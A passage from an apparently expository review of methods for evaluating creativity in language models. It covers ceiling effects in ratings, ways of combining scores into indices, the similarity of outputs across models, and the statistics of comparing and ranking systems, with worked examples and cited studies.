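Both values describe the example correctly. AC1 is high because the raters usually give the same answer. Kappa is low because the raters failed ten outputs between them but never the same one. A company that only wants to know whether most outputs are acceptable can rely on the high agreement. The low kappa matters to someone who wants to find the bad outputs or rank systems by how many they produce. Reporting only AC1 would hide this disagreement, so it's better to give both coefficients and the table of counts.

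### What a tie at the top means

Two systems can both get a perfect average from a judge and still differ in quality. Their outputs might average 8 and 12 on a longer scale but all get 5s on a five-point scale.

Statistical tests can appear to confirm the mistake. Researchers use equivalence tests to show that two groups differ by less than some small amount. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) ran simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods* and found that ceiling effects biased the decisions of these tests. In the worst cases, the results became more biased and more certain as the ceiling effect grew.

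A ceiling can hide a difference, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute over an experiment in which people judged moral wrongs less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and Schnall, who ran the original study, argued that too many people had given the maximum rating. Other researchers reanalyzed the data in several ways, including with a model designed for ceilings, and still found no significant effect. When many scores are at the maximum, it may be impossible to determine whether there is a difference without better measurements or a suitable analysis.

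Perfect scores also don't show that a system has reached the limit of creativity, since a rubric can leave out qualities that people value. In an example from the data company Surge AI, the rubric requires only an eight-line poem about the moon, so a dull poem can get full marks.

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measured one dimension with a ceiling and others without one. Fifteen models each designed 160 web pages, such as dashboards and settings pages. Appropriateness was the share of yes-or-no criteria that a design met, such as including the requested content and controls. Originality was how much a design differed from other models' designs for the same brief, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also gave each model pairs of briefs with the same goal but different products and measured how much its design changed, which they call creative range.

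| | Lowest model | Highest model | Human designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 93.4% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Originality | .547 | .646 | .764 |
| Creative range | .472 | .634 | .902 |

All 15 models scored well below the human designs on two of the three measures, but five met more of the criteria for appropriateness than the human designs did. Appropriateness alone would suggest that these five had no room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest appropriateness score but ranked 13th for originality.

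A program assigned the originality scores instead of raters. The researchers checked it on 100 pairs of designs they had labeled as distinct or not. Given one distinct pair and one that wasn't, it scored the distinct pair higher about 85% of the time. The researchers all work for Kombai, which makes AI products for designing interfaces.

The scores for people and models also aren't fully comparable. The originality score for human designs measures how much they differ from the models' designs, not from other people's. Because several designers made the human designs, creative range may compare the work of two different people, whereas it compares each model only with itself. The human advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table, but these measures still separate the models far better than appropriateness does.

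### Finding a ceiling

The easiest safeguard is to report how many scores are at the top of the scale. The judge's average for the human stories' creativity was 4.90. On a scale of whole numbers, every score below 5 is at least one point lower, so at most about 10% of the scores can have been below 5. It is much harder to infer the distribution from an average of 4.2, which could come from nearly all 4s or from a mixture of 5s and 2s.

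Some fields have cutoffs for ceiling effects. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Persian Version of Adult Food Preferences Questionnaire (FPQ-Adult)* reports a ceiling effect when at least 15% of people get the highest possible score. That cutoff is too strict for a single rating from 1 to 5, since raters who used all five points equally often would give the top score 20% of the time. It makes more sense for a total score over many items.

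Meier (2022), in *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, uses another check, which finds a ceiling if the average plus one to two standard deviations reaches the maximum. People's creativity ratings for the AI stories had an average of 3.27 and a standard deviation of about 0.9. Adding one standard deviation gives 4.17, but adding two gives 5.07, which is above the maximum. The two-deviation version would therefore flag ratings that have plenty of room to go higher. The share of top scores is easier to interpret.

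It also helps to know whether the scale or the outputs caused the ceiling. In Meier's study, parolees' ratings of their relationships with counselors and parole officers bunched near the top. Their ratings on two other questionnaires, about drug problems and negative feelings, didn't, so they were not simply giving high scores to everything. Of the 316 who rated their counselors, 44% gave the same answer to all seven questions.

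For stories, researchers can do something similar by adding outputs of known quality. If a judge gives a 5 to a deliberately clichéd story, the judge or its rubric is at fault. If it gives low scores to weak stories and 5s to all the models' stories, the models' stories may be too good for the scale to distinguish. Strong human work can show whether the scale has room for better stories. The *New Yorker* stories in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study failed some of the tests, so a better story could have scored higher. Llama gave stories by Reddit users an average of 4.90 out of 5, so even a much better story could have scored only 0.10 points above that average.

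A model could surpass human work in creativity, but raters who can't tell an amateur's story from a celebrated author's are unlikely to recognize a model that writes better than either.

### Making room on the scale

Harder prompts can bring scores down from the ceiling if they make the quality being rated harder to achieve. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark in which every story of 400 to 500 words must include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation. The elements make the task harder, but a model could fit them all into a stale plot. A prompt with an overused premise might test originality better, because the most likely story would be a cliché. Researchers should check whether a harder prompt spreads out the originality scores and not only the scores for following instructions.

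Finer anchors are another option. Meier notes that scales with more than two response options usually have fewer ceilings. The Korean rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* had coarse anchors. Its criterion for whether the style suited the genre allowed only 0 or 5 points, and 70 of the 72 ratings for model-written essays were 5s. Creative content was scored either 0 or 10. In 47 of 1,440 scores, the human raters made up values in between, with no defined meaning.

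If a scale is extended, the new points need descriptions that distinguish good work from excellent work. If Llama's scale had gone up to 10 and a 10 had meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence", every AI story might have got a 10. For originality, a 5 could mean that the main idea is uncommon, a 7 that the rater has never seen it before, and a 9 that it also changes how the story's other parts fit together. Raters may not apply such distinctions reliably, so researchers would have to test the descriptions on a few strong outputs first.

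Raters can also compare two outputs directly, as in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), where people judged the creativity of models' marketing ideas without an explicit rubric. A choice between two outputs has no top score. In the earlier example, raters who could tell which output was better would choose system B's over system A's about 71% of the time. If scores were cut off at 5, about 31% of the same pairs would tie at the maximum.

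Similarly, in medical research, *The Diabetes Treatment Satisfaction Questionnaire change version (DTSQc)* reports that asking patients how their satisfaction had changed detected improvements better than the original questionnaire, which asked how satisfied they were.

Forced choice adds noise when two outputs are equal, because the rater has to pick one anyway. Allowing draws avoids this but raises the question of what a draw means. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the usual way of treating draws in contests between models. Forced choice also won't remove a shared bias, since a judge that prefers AI prose can prefer it in every pair.

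The other drawback is the loss of a fixed standard. The story benchmark that Epoch AI describes used to average 0-to-10 grades from seven LLM judges, but later versions compare stories in pairs. Epoch AI stopped updating its page because a model's rating under the new system can change when other models are added or removed, even if its stories stay the same. Surge AI combines harder prompts with more than 5,000 blind comparisons by expert writers, which should help separate strong models but can't measure how good the best one is in absolute terms. Including the same strong human outputs in every round would give the ratings a more stable reference point.

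A dimension that nearly every system passes can also become an entry requirement. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) scores words that models produce in response to a cue. It checks whether the words are related to the cue and ranks models on novelty only if they pass, which all the tested models did. Rusia and colleagues, by contrast, standardize appropriateness and give it half the weight in their overall score. The models differ so little on it that meeting about 1.6 percentage points more of the criteria counts as a standard deviation. An entry requirement doesn't magnify such small gaps, but it also ignores any that matter to users.

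If the ratings already exist, a statistical model can sometimes correct for the ceiling. A Tobit model, which economists developed for cut-off data, treats a score below the maximum as exact and a score at the maximum as "at least this high". It then estimates the averages that best explain both kinds of score. Wang and Li applied it to 96 young adults who tried to remember 12 words twice. A third got the maximum the first time and 42% the second time. The ordinary average rose by 0.18 words (p = .094), while the model estimated a rise of 0.38 (p = .045).

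The correction assumes that the hidden scores follow a bell curve. This is plausible for memory tests but hard to check for creativity, because the part of the curve above the ceiling can't be observed. For ratings in whole numbers, an ordinal model often fits better. It treats each rating as a band on a continuous scale of quality and estimates where the bands begin and end, so it doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

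Both kinds of statistical model need some scores below the maximum. In the first example, 58% of system A's scores and 27% of system B's would be below 5, which is enough to estimate how far apart the systems are. None of the judge's creativity scores for the 100 AI stories are below 5. Any underlying average far enough above 5 would fit them equally well, so only new ratings on a better scale could show which of the five language models wrote the most creative stories.

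## Combining ratings into one index

Turning a table of ratings into one number per system takes several rounds of averaging. Researchers usually average the raters' scores for each output, then average the output scores for each task. They put the tasks on a common scale, combine dimensions such as novelty and usefulness, and average over tasks or domains. After the first step, a high score on one output, dimension, task or domain can offset a low score on another, and researchers have to decide where that is acceptable.

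### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose system A averages 4.6 for novelty and 2.0 for usefulness on a 1-to-5 scale, while system B averages 3.2 for both.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: (novelty + usefulness) ÷ 2 | 3.30 | 3.20 |
| Geometric mean: √(novelty × usefulness) | 3.03 | 3.20 |
| Lower of the two scores | 2.00 | 3.20 |

The arithmetic mean puts A first. It treats a point of novelty as worth the same no matter how useful the idea is. The geometric mean puts B first because it rises most when the weaker dimension improves. This is closer to the standard definition of creativity, which requires both novelty and usefulness. Kim and Runco's multiplied score would also put B first, for the same reason. If the index is the lower of the two scores, a high score on one dimension can't make up for a low score on the other.

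The weights matter as much as the rule. A wins if novelty gets more than 46% of the weight in a weighted arithmetic mean, or more than 56% in a weighted geometric mean. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study implicitly gave novelty 22%, and at that weight A loses under both rules.

A geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, an idea rated 5 for novelty and 1 for usefulness gets √5 = 2.24, which beats an idea rated 2 for both. But 1 is the lowest possible rating, so it arguably means "no use at all". If we first convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the first idea gets 0 and the second gets .25. Researchers who want a useless idea to score 0 therefore have to convert the scale before they multiply the ratings.

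Researchers who use the geometric mean have to combine the dimensions for each output before averaging the outputs. Suppose half of a system's ideas get a 5 for novelty and a 1 for usefulness, and the other half get the reverse. The system averages 3 on both dimensions, so the geometric mean of its averages is 3, although each idea scores only about 2.24. The arithmetic mean gives 3 in either order. This discrepancy could easily occur with the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), where more original answers tend to be less useful.

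### Putting tasks on one scale

A rating from 1 to 5 and a percentage can't go into the same average until they share a scale. A common way to rescale them is:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

"Lowest" and "highest" can mean the ends of the scale or the scores of the worst and best systems. In the second case, a system's score depends on which others take part. In this invented example, three systems do two tasks, and then a fourth joins.

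| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Index without D | Index with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | .67 | .92 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.4 | .75 | .75 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.8 | .00 | .38 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.0 | – | .00 |

Adding D to the comparison moves A ahead of B, although neither A nor B has produced anything new. A trails B by 0.4 points on task 2. D did so badly on that task that it widened the range, so the gap shrinks from two-thirds of the range to one-sixth. Adding D also reverses the ranking if we convert each task to z-scores across the systems. If we use the ends of the 1-to-5 scale instead, A leads by .625 to .613 with or without D.

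When the ends of the scale are used, a dimension on which the systems differ widely has more influence on the ranking than one on which they are close, even if both have the same official weight. Z-scores remove this difference in spread, but they can magnify gaps too small to matter, as they do for appropriateness in *Design Creativity Bench*.

### CreativityPrism

In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, all now old, on eight tasks in three domains: divergent thinking, creative writing, and logical reasoning (mathematics and programming). They sorted 17 measures into three dimensions and rescaled each measure to its possible range.

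| Dimension | What it is meant to capture | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the output does what the task requires | .268 | .749 |
| Novelty | How far it departs from common or existing answers | .336 | .616 |
| Diversity | How varied the model's answers are | .445 | .742 |

The overall score weights quality, novelty and diversity equally. But the models differ by .48 on quality and by only .28 on novelty and .30 on diversity, so quality has the most influence on which model ranks first. DeepSeek-V3 ranks first overall and fourth for diversity. Because the small model OLMo2-7B ranks seventh for diversity and 16th for novelty, Hou and colleagues object to merging the two dimensions into a single originality score. They offer the overall score only as a convenience and advise researchers to choose the dimension that suits their purpose.

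Within each dimension, the index averages the measures for each task first, then averages the task scores. Suppose one task has three novelty measures, with scores of .2, .3 and .4, and another has a single measure with a score of .9. Averaging by task gives (.3 + .9) ÷ 2 = .60, while averaging all four measures gives .45. Averaging by task stops a task from counting more just because it has more measures.

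Hou and colleagues compared four ways of combining the results, using either scores or ranks and giving equal weight to either tasks or individual measures. The resulting model rankings were very similar, with correlations of at least .92. The same eight models ranked highest under all four methods, and no model moved more than five places. However, all four methods let strong results on some dimensions offset weak results on others, and all weighted the dimensions or domains equally.

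Taking a geometric mean of the published scores on the three dimensions leaves the top nine models in the same order, because the strongest models do fairly well on all three. The models range from small ones that run on a single computer to the leading systems of early 2025, so almost any sensible rule would separate the best from the worst. The choice of rule matters more for models with similar scores.

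### What an agreement rule removes

Five of the eight tasks use LLM judges. For the subjective measures, Hou and colleagues first measured agreement among the human raters with Fleiss' kappa and kept only measures that scored at least .40. The judge also had to match the other human raters about as well as the person it would replace did.

This rule excludes scores that might be mostly noise, but it also changes what the index measures. The originality measure for one set of questions, based on Torrance's tests, fell below .40, so they dropped it and kept fluency, flexibility and elaboration. They also removed two of the seven question types, one of them story writing, because annotators found judging the answers very subjective. Only five of the 14 story tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues met both requirements, including all three originality tests but none of the elaboration tests.

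If raters disagree because of taste, an index that keeps only the measures they agree on will favor qualities that are easy to recognize. This rule can also remove a sound measure because the sampled outputs were too similar.

A different sample of answers could also easily have changed which measures passed the cutoff. The originality measure that failed was rated on only 42 answers, and the lowest kappa among the measures that passed was exactly .400.

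Some of the excluded measures might have been reliable enough to include if more raters had scored them. The rule is based on how well individual raters agree, but an index can use the average of their ratings. The creativity ratings in *PainterBench* would have failed a cutoff of .40 for individual raters, even though the 12-rater averages had a reliability of .80.

A measure can pass the rule and still be invalid. In the programming task, novelty is the share of techniques in a model's program that human solutions don't use. Annotators agreed well enough about which techniques a program used (kappa = .47). But Hou and colleagues point out that nonsense code would get a perfect novelty score, since it uses none of the standard techniques. The mathematics task avoids this problem by counting a solution as novel only if it is correct.

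The novelty measures also correlate weakly with one another. Across the 17 models, novelty in programming correlated at −.25 with surprise in short stories. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty is always relative to something, and the tasks use different comparisons, such as known solutions or text on the web. They see the weak correlations as a strength, because each measure adds information. But the weak correlations also mean that two models with a novelty score of .50 can be unusual in quite different ways.

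### One factor across 83 models

AGC-Bench, by Beaty and colleagues, converts the scores of 83 models to z-scores on each of its 67 text datasets, then averages each model's z-scores across the datasets. A model's overall score is therefore its average position among these 83 models, and it can fall when stronger models are added.

The 67 datasets cover six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, STEM, stories, figurative language and humor. Because each dataset counts equally, the 20 story datasets make up 30% of the overall score, rather than the 17% they would if domains counted equally. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest mean z-score, at 0.80 against 0.74 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 has the higher median (0.93 against 0.88), so it does better on a typical dataset and worse on some unusual ones.

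Beaty and colleagues then asked whether models that do well in one domain also do well in the others. They scored every model in each of the six domains and ran a factor analysis, which finds one underlying number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in the six scores as possible. This first factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. They call it *c*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests.

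We can see what 81.5% means with a simplified case. If every pair of domains had the same correlation, r, the first factor would account for:

share = (1 + 5r) ÷ 6

A share of 81.5% corresponds to r = .78, so we can predict a model's rank for stories fairly well from its rank for humor.

Individual tasks may correlate much more weakly than domain averages, because averaging many tasks cancels out their peculiarities. In CreativityPrism, two measures correlated at .49 on average if they came from the same domain and at .34 if they didn't. With correlations like these, a factor analysis of six measures, one from each of six domains, would give a first factor that explains about 45% of the variance. Averaging 11 measures in each domain first, roughly the number of datasets per domain in AGC-Bench, would raise this to about 69%. The first factor can therefore explain a large share of the variance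 in domain averages even if models perform quite differently on single tasks.

The factor could also come from the judges. If the same LLM judges favor certain models' prose, those models will score well in every domain that uses judges. Beaty and colleagues corrected for each judge's leniency using Judge Response Theory and analyzed formula-scored and judge-scored datasets separately. The first factor accounted for 73.6% of the variance in the formula-scored datasets and 85.5% in the judge-scored ones, with five domains in each analysis. Judges therefore can't have created the whole factor. The higher share for judge-scored datasets is consistent with a shared preference among the judges, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

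A third possibility is that *c* is just general ability. Beaty and colleagues gave the models puzzles about strings of letters in shuffled alphabets, which test reasoning with little help from memory. Scores on these puzzles correlated at .55 with the overall creativity score. After they removed the part of each domain score that puzzle scores could predict, the first factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance.

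The puzzles are a fairly weak control, because the creativity score correlates more strongly with a broad index of knowledge, reasoning and programming (.77 by rank). Using that index as the control would leave an estimated 71% or so, based on the published correlations and assuming the index is related to the domains only through *c*. The same method gives 76% for the puzzles, close to the published result, so the estimate is probably reasonable. General ability, at least as these tests measure it, doesn't explain most of the factor.

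### What a common ranking means

The factor still doesn't show that creativity is one ability, because it describes differences between models, and abilities can vary together across models without depending on each other inside any of them. Newer laptops tend to have better screens, batteries and processors than older ones, so a factor analysis of laptops would find a strong general factor, but replacing the battery wouldn't improve the screen. Similarly, a developer with more money can use more training data, build a larger model and hire more people to refine its writing. That would improve both the model's jokes and its scientific ideas, even if the model produced them in unrelated ways.

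A more direct test would be to train a model on one kind of creative task, such as metaphors, and see whether it improves on the others. If it does, and a model trained the same amount on uncreative tasks doesn't, the creative tasks probably depend on something in common.

Other results from Beaty and colleagues suggest that the factor depends on the choice of tasks. Models and people both did five tasks, and a program scored their answers for novelty and diversity. Models performed more consistently across tasks than people did, with a Cronbach's alpha of .64 compared with .42. But with five tasks, an alpha of .64 corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of only about .26, far below the .78 between AGC-Bench's domains.

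The two rankings of models also disagreed substantially (correlation = .56). Among 80 models, the small model Ministral 8B ranked 69th on AGC-Bench but 3rd on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th on AGC-Bench and last on the five tasks. If AGC-Bench and the five tasks both measured a single creative ability well, such large differences should be rare.

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* that a model can do well on one measure of creativity without doing well on another. They gave 55 models four short tests, including the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. They compared the results with existing benchmarks of creative writing, scientific ideas, combining concepts, and how much a model's answers vary across repeats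 of the same question. The paper first appeared in May 2026 as *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models*.

No test predicted all of these. The DAT was the best predictor of creative writing, even after the researchers controlled for scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. None of the four tests significantly predicted the variety of repeated answers. The benchmarks themselves also had very different relationships with general ability:

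| Benchmark | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Creative writing, users' choices (Chatbot Arena) | .87 |
| Creative writing, LLM judge (EQ-Bench) | .77 |
| Combining concepts (Kombine) | .61 |
| Stories with required elements (Mazur) | .47 |
| Scientific ideas (LiveIdeaBench) | .18 |
| Variety of repeated answers (NoveltyBench) | −.32 |
| Variety of repeated answers (Hivemind) | −.59 |

Models with more general ability wrote better stories but repeated themselves more. Some of these correlations come from small numbers of models, so their values are uncertain. Still, AGC-Bench might have found a weaker general factor if it had included variety across repeated answers as a domain.

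### Repetition across outputs

An average of ratings for single outputs can't detect this kind of repetition. The model with the highest DAT score, GPT-5.4, used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Each list got a high score because the words within it were very different, even though the lists overlapped a lot. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

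Even an index with a diversity score can miss repetition across a model's responses. CreativityPrism asks for 100 lists of words and counts the DAT score as diversity, but that score measures only how different the words within a list are. A model that gave the same high-scoring list 100 times would still score very well on diversity.

Different models also give similar answers. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave people and models the AUT, the DAT and a word-association task. Its 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, reports results for 102 people and seven models from different developers. A program scored how original each answer was and how much answers differed in meaning between people or between models. Higher scores mean more originality or variety.

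| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| AUT, originality | .711 | .696 |
| AUT, variety between respondents | .459 | .738 |
| DAT, originality | .801 | .753 |
| DAT, variety between respondents | .665 | .819 |

The models' answers were slightly more original than people's on both tasks but much more similar to one another. An index based on the originality scores would rank the models above people and hide the difference in variety. The researchers compared one-word AUT answers to check whether the models' answers were alike only in form. The gap in variety shrank but remained large (.708 against .850).

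They also told the models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promised $200 for the highest score. Variety on the AUT rose to .576, still well below people's .738. According to Neuroscience News' *AI "Creativity" is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, raising the temperature also made answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel while different models' ideas stayed similar in meaning.

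Whether models are becoming more alike depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average difference in meaning between answers from different developers' models fell from about .50 to below .40 on the AUT, but only from about .34 to .32 on 100 everyday open-ended requests. These requests came from the 26,000 collected for *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of repetition within and between models.

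Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, reached a different conclusion with 25 measures of similarity. Models released between 2024 and 2026 became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But they became less like other models on 14 of 21. To express how alike two models are, Qiu and colleagues use:

similarity = (random − between) ÷ (random − within)

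The ratio is (random − between) ÷ (random − within), where "within" is the average difference between two answers from the same model to the same question, "between" is the average difference between two models' answers to that question, and "random" is the average difference between answers picked at random from all questions. A value of 1 means switching models adds no variety. The ratio was (.895 − .176) ÷ (.895 − .101) = .91 for overall meaning, the usual measure, but only .34 for overlap in wording.

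The figure is high partly because the measure gives high similarity scores to texts on the same topic. When people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, their ratings correlated at .42 with this measure and at .61 with one that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Patel and colleagues used the first kind of measure, as did Wenger and Kenett, so their results may overstate how similar the models' ideas are. This weakens the comparison between models more than the comparison with people, because the same program scored the models' and people's answers to the same prompts.

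To include repetition in an index, researchers have to collect several answers to each prompt and score them as a set. Suppose two systems each give ten answers:

| | Average rating | Different ideas | Sum of ratings, counting each idea once |
|---|---|---|---|
| System R | 4.5 | 2 | 9.0 |
| System V | 3.8 | 8 | 30.4 |

R has the better average, but V gives someone who is brainstorming far more ideas to use. The last column is flawed, though, because ten different ideas each given the lowest mark would score 10 and beat R. Counting only ideas above some minimum quality would be better. NoveltyBench does something similar by rewarding answers that are both good and different from earlier ones. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) instead gives one score for novelty and diversity and another for how well the answers fulfill the task.

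Reporting novelty and appropriateness separately is safer when the two conflict. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* found that more advanced models tended to give more appropriate but less novel answers, so the choice of weights can determine whether a small or an advanced model ranks first. The right weight for diversity also depends on how people use the system. Someone who wants one wedding speech has little reason to care whether the model would write nine more like it. For a publisher that asks for a hundred story ideas, or a teacher whose whole class uses the same chatbot, repetition could matter more than a small difference in average quality.

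## Comparing systems

Raters can agree closely about individual outputs without settling which system is better. Suppose two models each write a story for the same 20 prompts, and all the raters agree on which story is better every time. If one model wins 11 to 9, the result could easily reverse on the next 20 prompts. Raters who disagree about most stories can still show that one model is better, if there are enough stories and raters for the disagreements to cancel out.

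### Three sources of error

Suppose that each system produces one output for each of P prompts, and R raters score every output. Three kinds of variance then make the gap between two systems' averages uncertain:

- **System-by-prompt variance (a):** a system may be good at jokes but weak at ghost stories. With one output per prompt, this also includes the luck of which output the model happened to produce.
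- **System-by-rater variance (b):** a rater may consistently like one system's style.
- **Residual variance (c):** this is the remaining noise in individual ratings.

The variance of the gap is:

variance = 2 × (a ÷ P + b ÷ R + c ÷ (P × R))

The 2 is there because both systems contribute error. The standard error, or typical size of the error, is the square root of this variance. With a = 0.30, b = 0.05, c = 0.60, 20 prompts and three raters:

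variance = 2 × (0.015 + 0.017 + 0.010) = 0.083, so the standard error is 0.29

If one system averages 3.6 and the other 3.3, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.27 to 0.87. Because this interval includes zero, the study can't show which system is better. The table shows the effect of adding prompts or raters.

| Prompts | Raters | Ratings per system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
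| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 3 | Unlimited | 0.18 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.17 |

Doubling the number of prompts helps about as much as doubling the number of raters. Increasing only one, even without limit, would not be enough, because the result would still depend on either the tastes of three particular raters or how representative the 20 prompts are. With 60 prompts and ten raters, a measured gap of 0.3 is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.3, about half of such studies would not find a significant difference.

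The same trade-off appears in real data. In a 2025 study of essay scoring, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, one human rater needed at least four prompts per task type to reach the target reliability, while two raters needed only two prompts.

System-by-prompt variance (a) can also increase raters' agreement on outputs while making comparisons of systems less certain. An intraclass correlation counts this variance as signal, because raters are meant to notice that one story is better than another, but it is noise when comparing systems. If two systems are equally good overall, two raters' scores for outputs on the same prompt correlate at a ÷ (a + b + c), which is .32 here. Doubling a to 0.60 raises that correlation to .48, but it also raises the standard error from 0.29 to 0.34.

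The formula omits prompt difficulty and rater severity because they affect both systems equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that such effects cancel only if the systems are evaluated under the same conditions. If a separate panel of three rated each system, and rater severity had a variance of 0.20, the standard error would rise from 0.29 to 0.47.

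### Errors that more data can't fix

A common mistake is to treat every rating as independent. In the example, this would give a standard error of √(2 × 0.95 ÷ 60) = 0.18 instead of 0.29, and a gap of 0.4 would wrongly look significant. Correcting this mistake can require more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that, on a dataset of toxic comments, the best number of raters rose from nine to 20 once the analysis tracked each rater's behavior across items.

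Confidence intervals based on a single judge and prompt wording become less reliable as the data grow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrated this with 4,676 contests, including some in creative writing, from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers. Messing had three LLM judges score each contest with five differently worded prompts and treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. A 95% interval based on one judge and wording should contain the truth 95% of the time, but with 2,000 contests it did so only 78% of the time. More contests made the interval narrower but left it centered on one judge's scores.

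Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit for AI agents, which are models connected to tools by software called a scaffold. They could rank combinations of model and scaffold very reliably (.94 to .99), but the models themselves much less so (.15 to .84), because each benchmark included only two or three scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about .10. In creativity studies, the wording of the prompt can have the same effect as the scaffold. A study that uses only one wording may rank combinations of model and prompt reliably but provide little evidence about how the models themselves compare.

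### How much one model varies

A model can produce very different work from the same prompt. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave 14 models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated nouns. Each model did the task 100 times with the same prompt. A program scored the lists, so none of the variation came from raters. The researchers converted the scores to percentiles relative to the scores of 8,907 people.

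The table shows five of the models, with standard deviations in brackets. The two prompts were identical except that one named the test. Newer models have replaced every model in the ranking, so it is out of date.

| Model | Average percentile, test named | Average percentile, test not named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.3 (8.3) | 78.7 (8.6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.1 (13.4) | 74.9 (16.5) |
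| Grok beta | 81.9 (12.2) | 79.7 (12.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.1 (13.8) | 49.5 (17.4) |
| GPT-4.5 | 74.6 (13.6) | 71.4 (15.1) |

When the prompt named the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 by 7.5 points on average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, GPT-4.5 would come out ahead in about 35% of studies that ran each model once. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the gap is 1.9 points, so Claude's lead is clear. But the top three models were within half a point of each other, and 100 runs each are too few to rank them.

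More runs of the same prompt can't show whether the result depends on that prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth place to seventh when the prompt didn't name the test. Both of its averages are precise, but a reader would judge the model quite differently depending on which one they saw.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured these sources of variation in 12 models, most of them newer. Each model received ten differently worded prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times each, and an automated system scored the answers for originality. Differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance and differences between wordings for 36%. Another 12% came from particular models doing better with particular wordings, and 11% from repeated sampling.

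The 36% doesn't affect the ranking if every model gets the same wordings. With W wordings and S responses to each, the reliability of the ranking is therefore:

reliability = 40.9 ÷ (40.9 + 12.1 ÷ W + 10.6 ÷ (W × S))

One response to one prompt wording gives a reliability of .64. A hundred responses to that wording raise it only to .77, while one response to each of ten wordings raises it to .95. For a fixed number of outputs, new prompts are better than repeated ones because each new prompt also brings a new sample. Repeats are useful when good prompts are scarce.

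These figures are probably optimistic for other studies. The 12 models ranged from a small one to Gemini 3 Pro, so they were fairly easy to tell apart. Each response was also a list, often of dozens of ideas, and averaging over a list removes some of the luck that would affect a single story.

A user may care more about a system's best responses than its average. Grok 4.1 came third on average originality but produced 66 of the most exceptional responses (roughly the top 1%), compared with 35 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest average. Someone who generates many lists and keeps the best one might prefer Grok.

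### Head-to-head choices

When raters choose between two outputs instead of scoring them, the Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a strength score, θ, for each system:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ of A − θ of B))

Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding 10 to every strength would change nothing. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes this as the common approach on modern leaderboards for language models.

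The model can predict the results of contests that never took place. If A beats B two-thirds of the time, its odds are 2 to 1. If B beats C 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C with odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number, its strength, describes each system. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The model would give all three the same strength and predict a 50% chance of winning for each system in every pair. Strength can also depend on the task, as in the study by Hopkins and colleagues, where the leading systems changed between design phases. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore lets each model's strength vary with features of the prompt.

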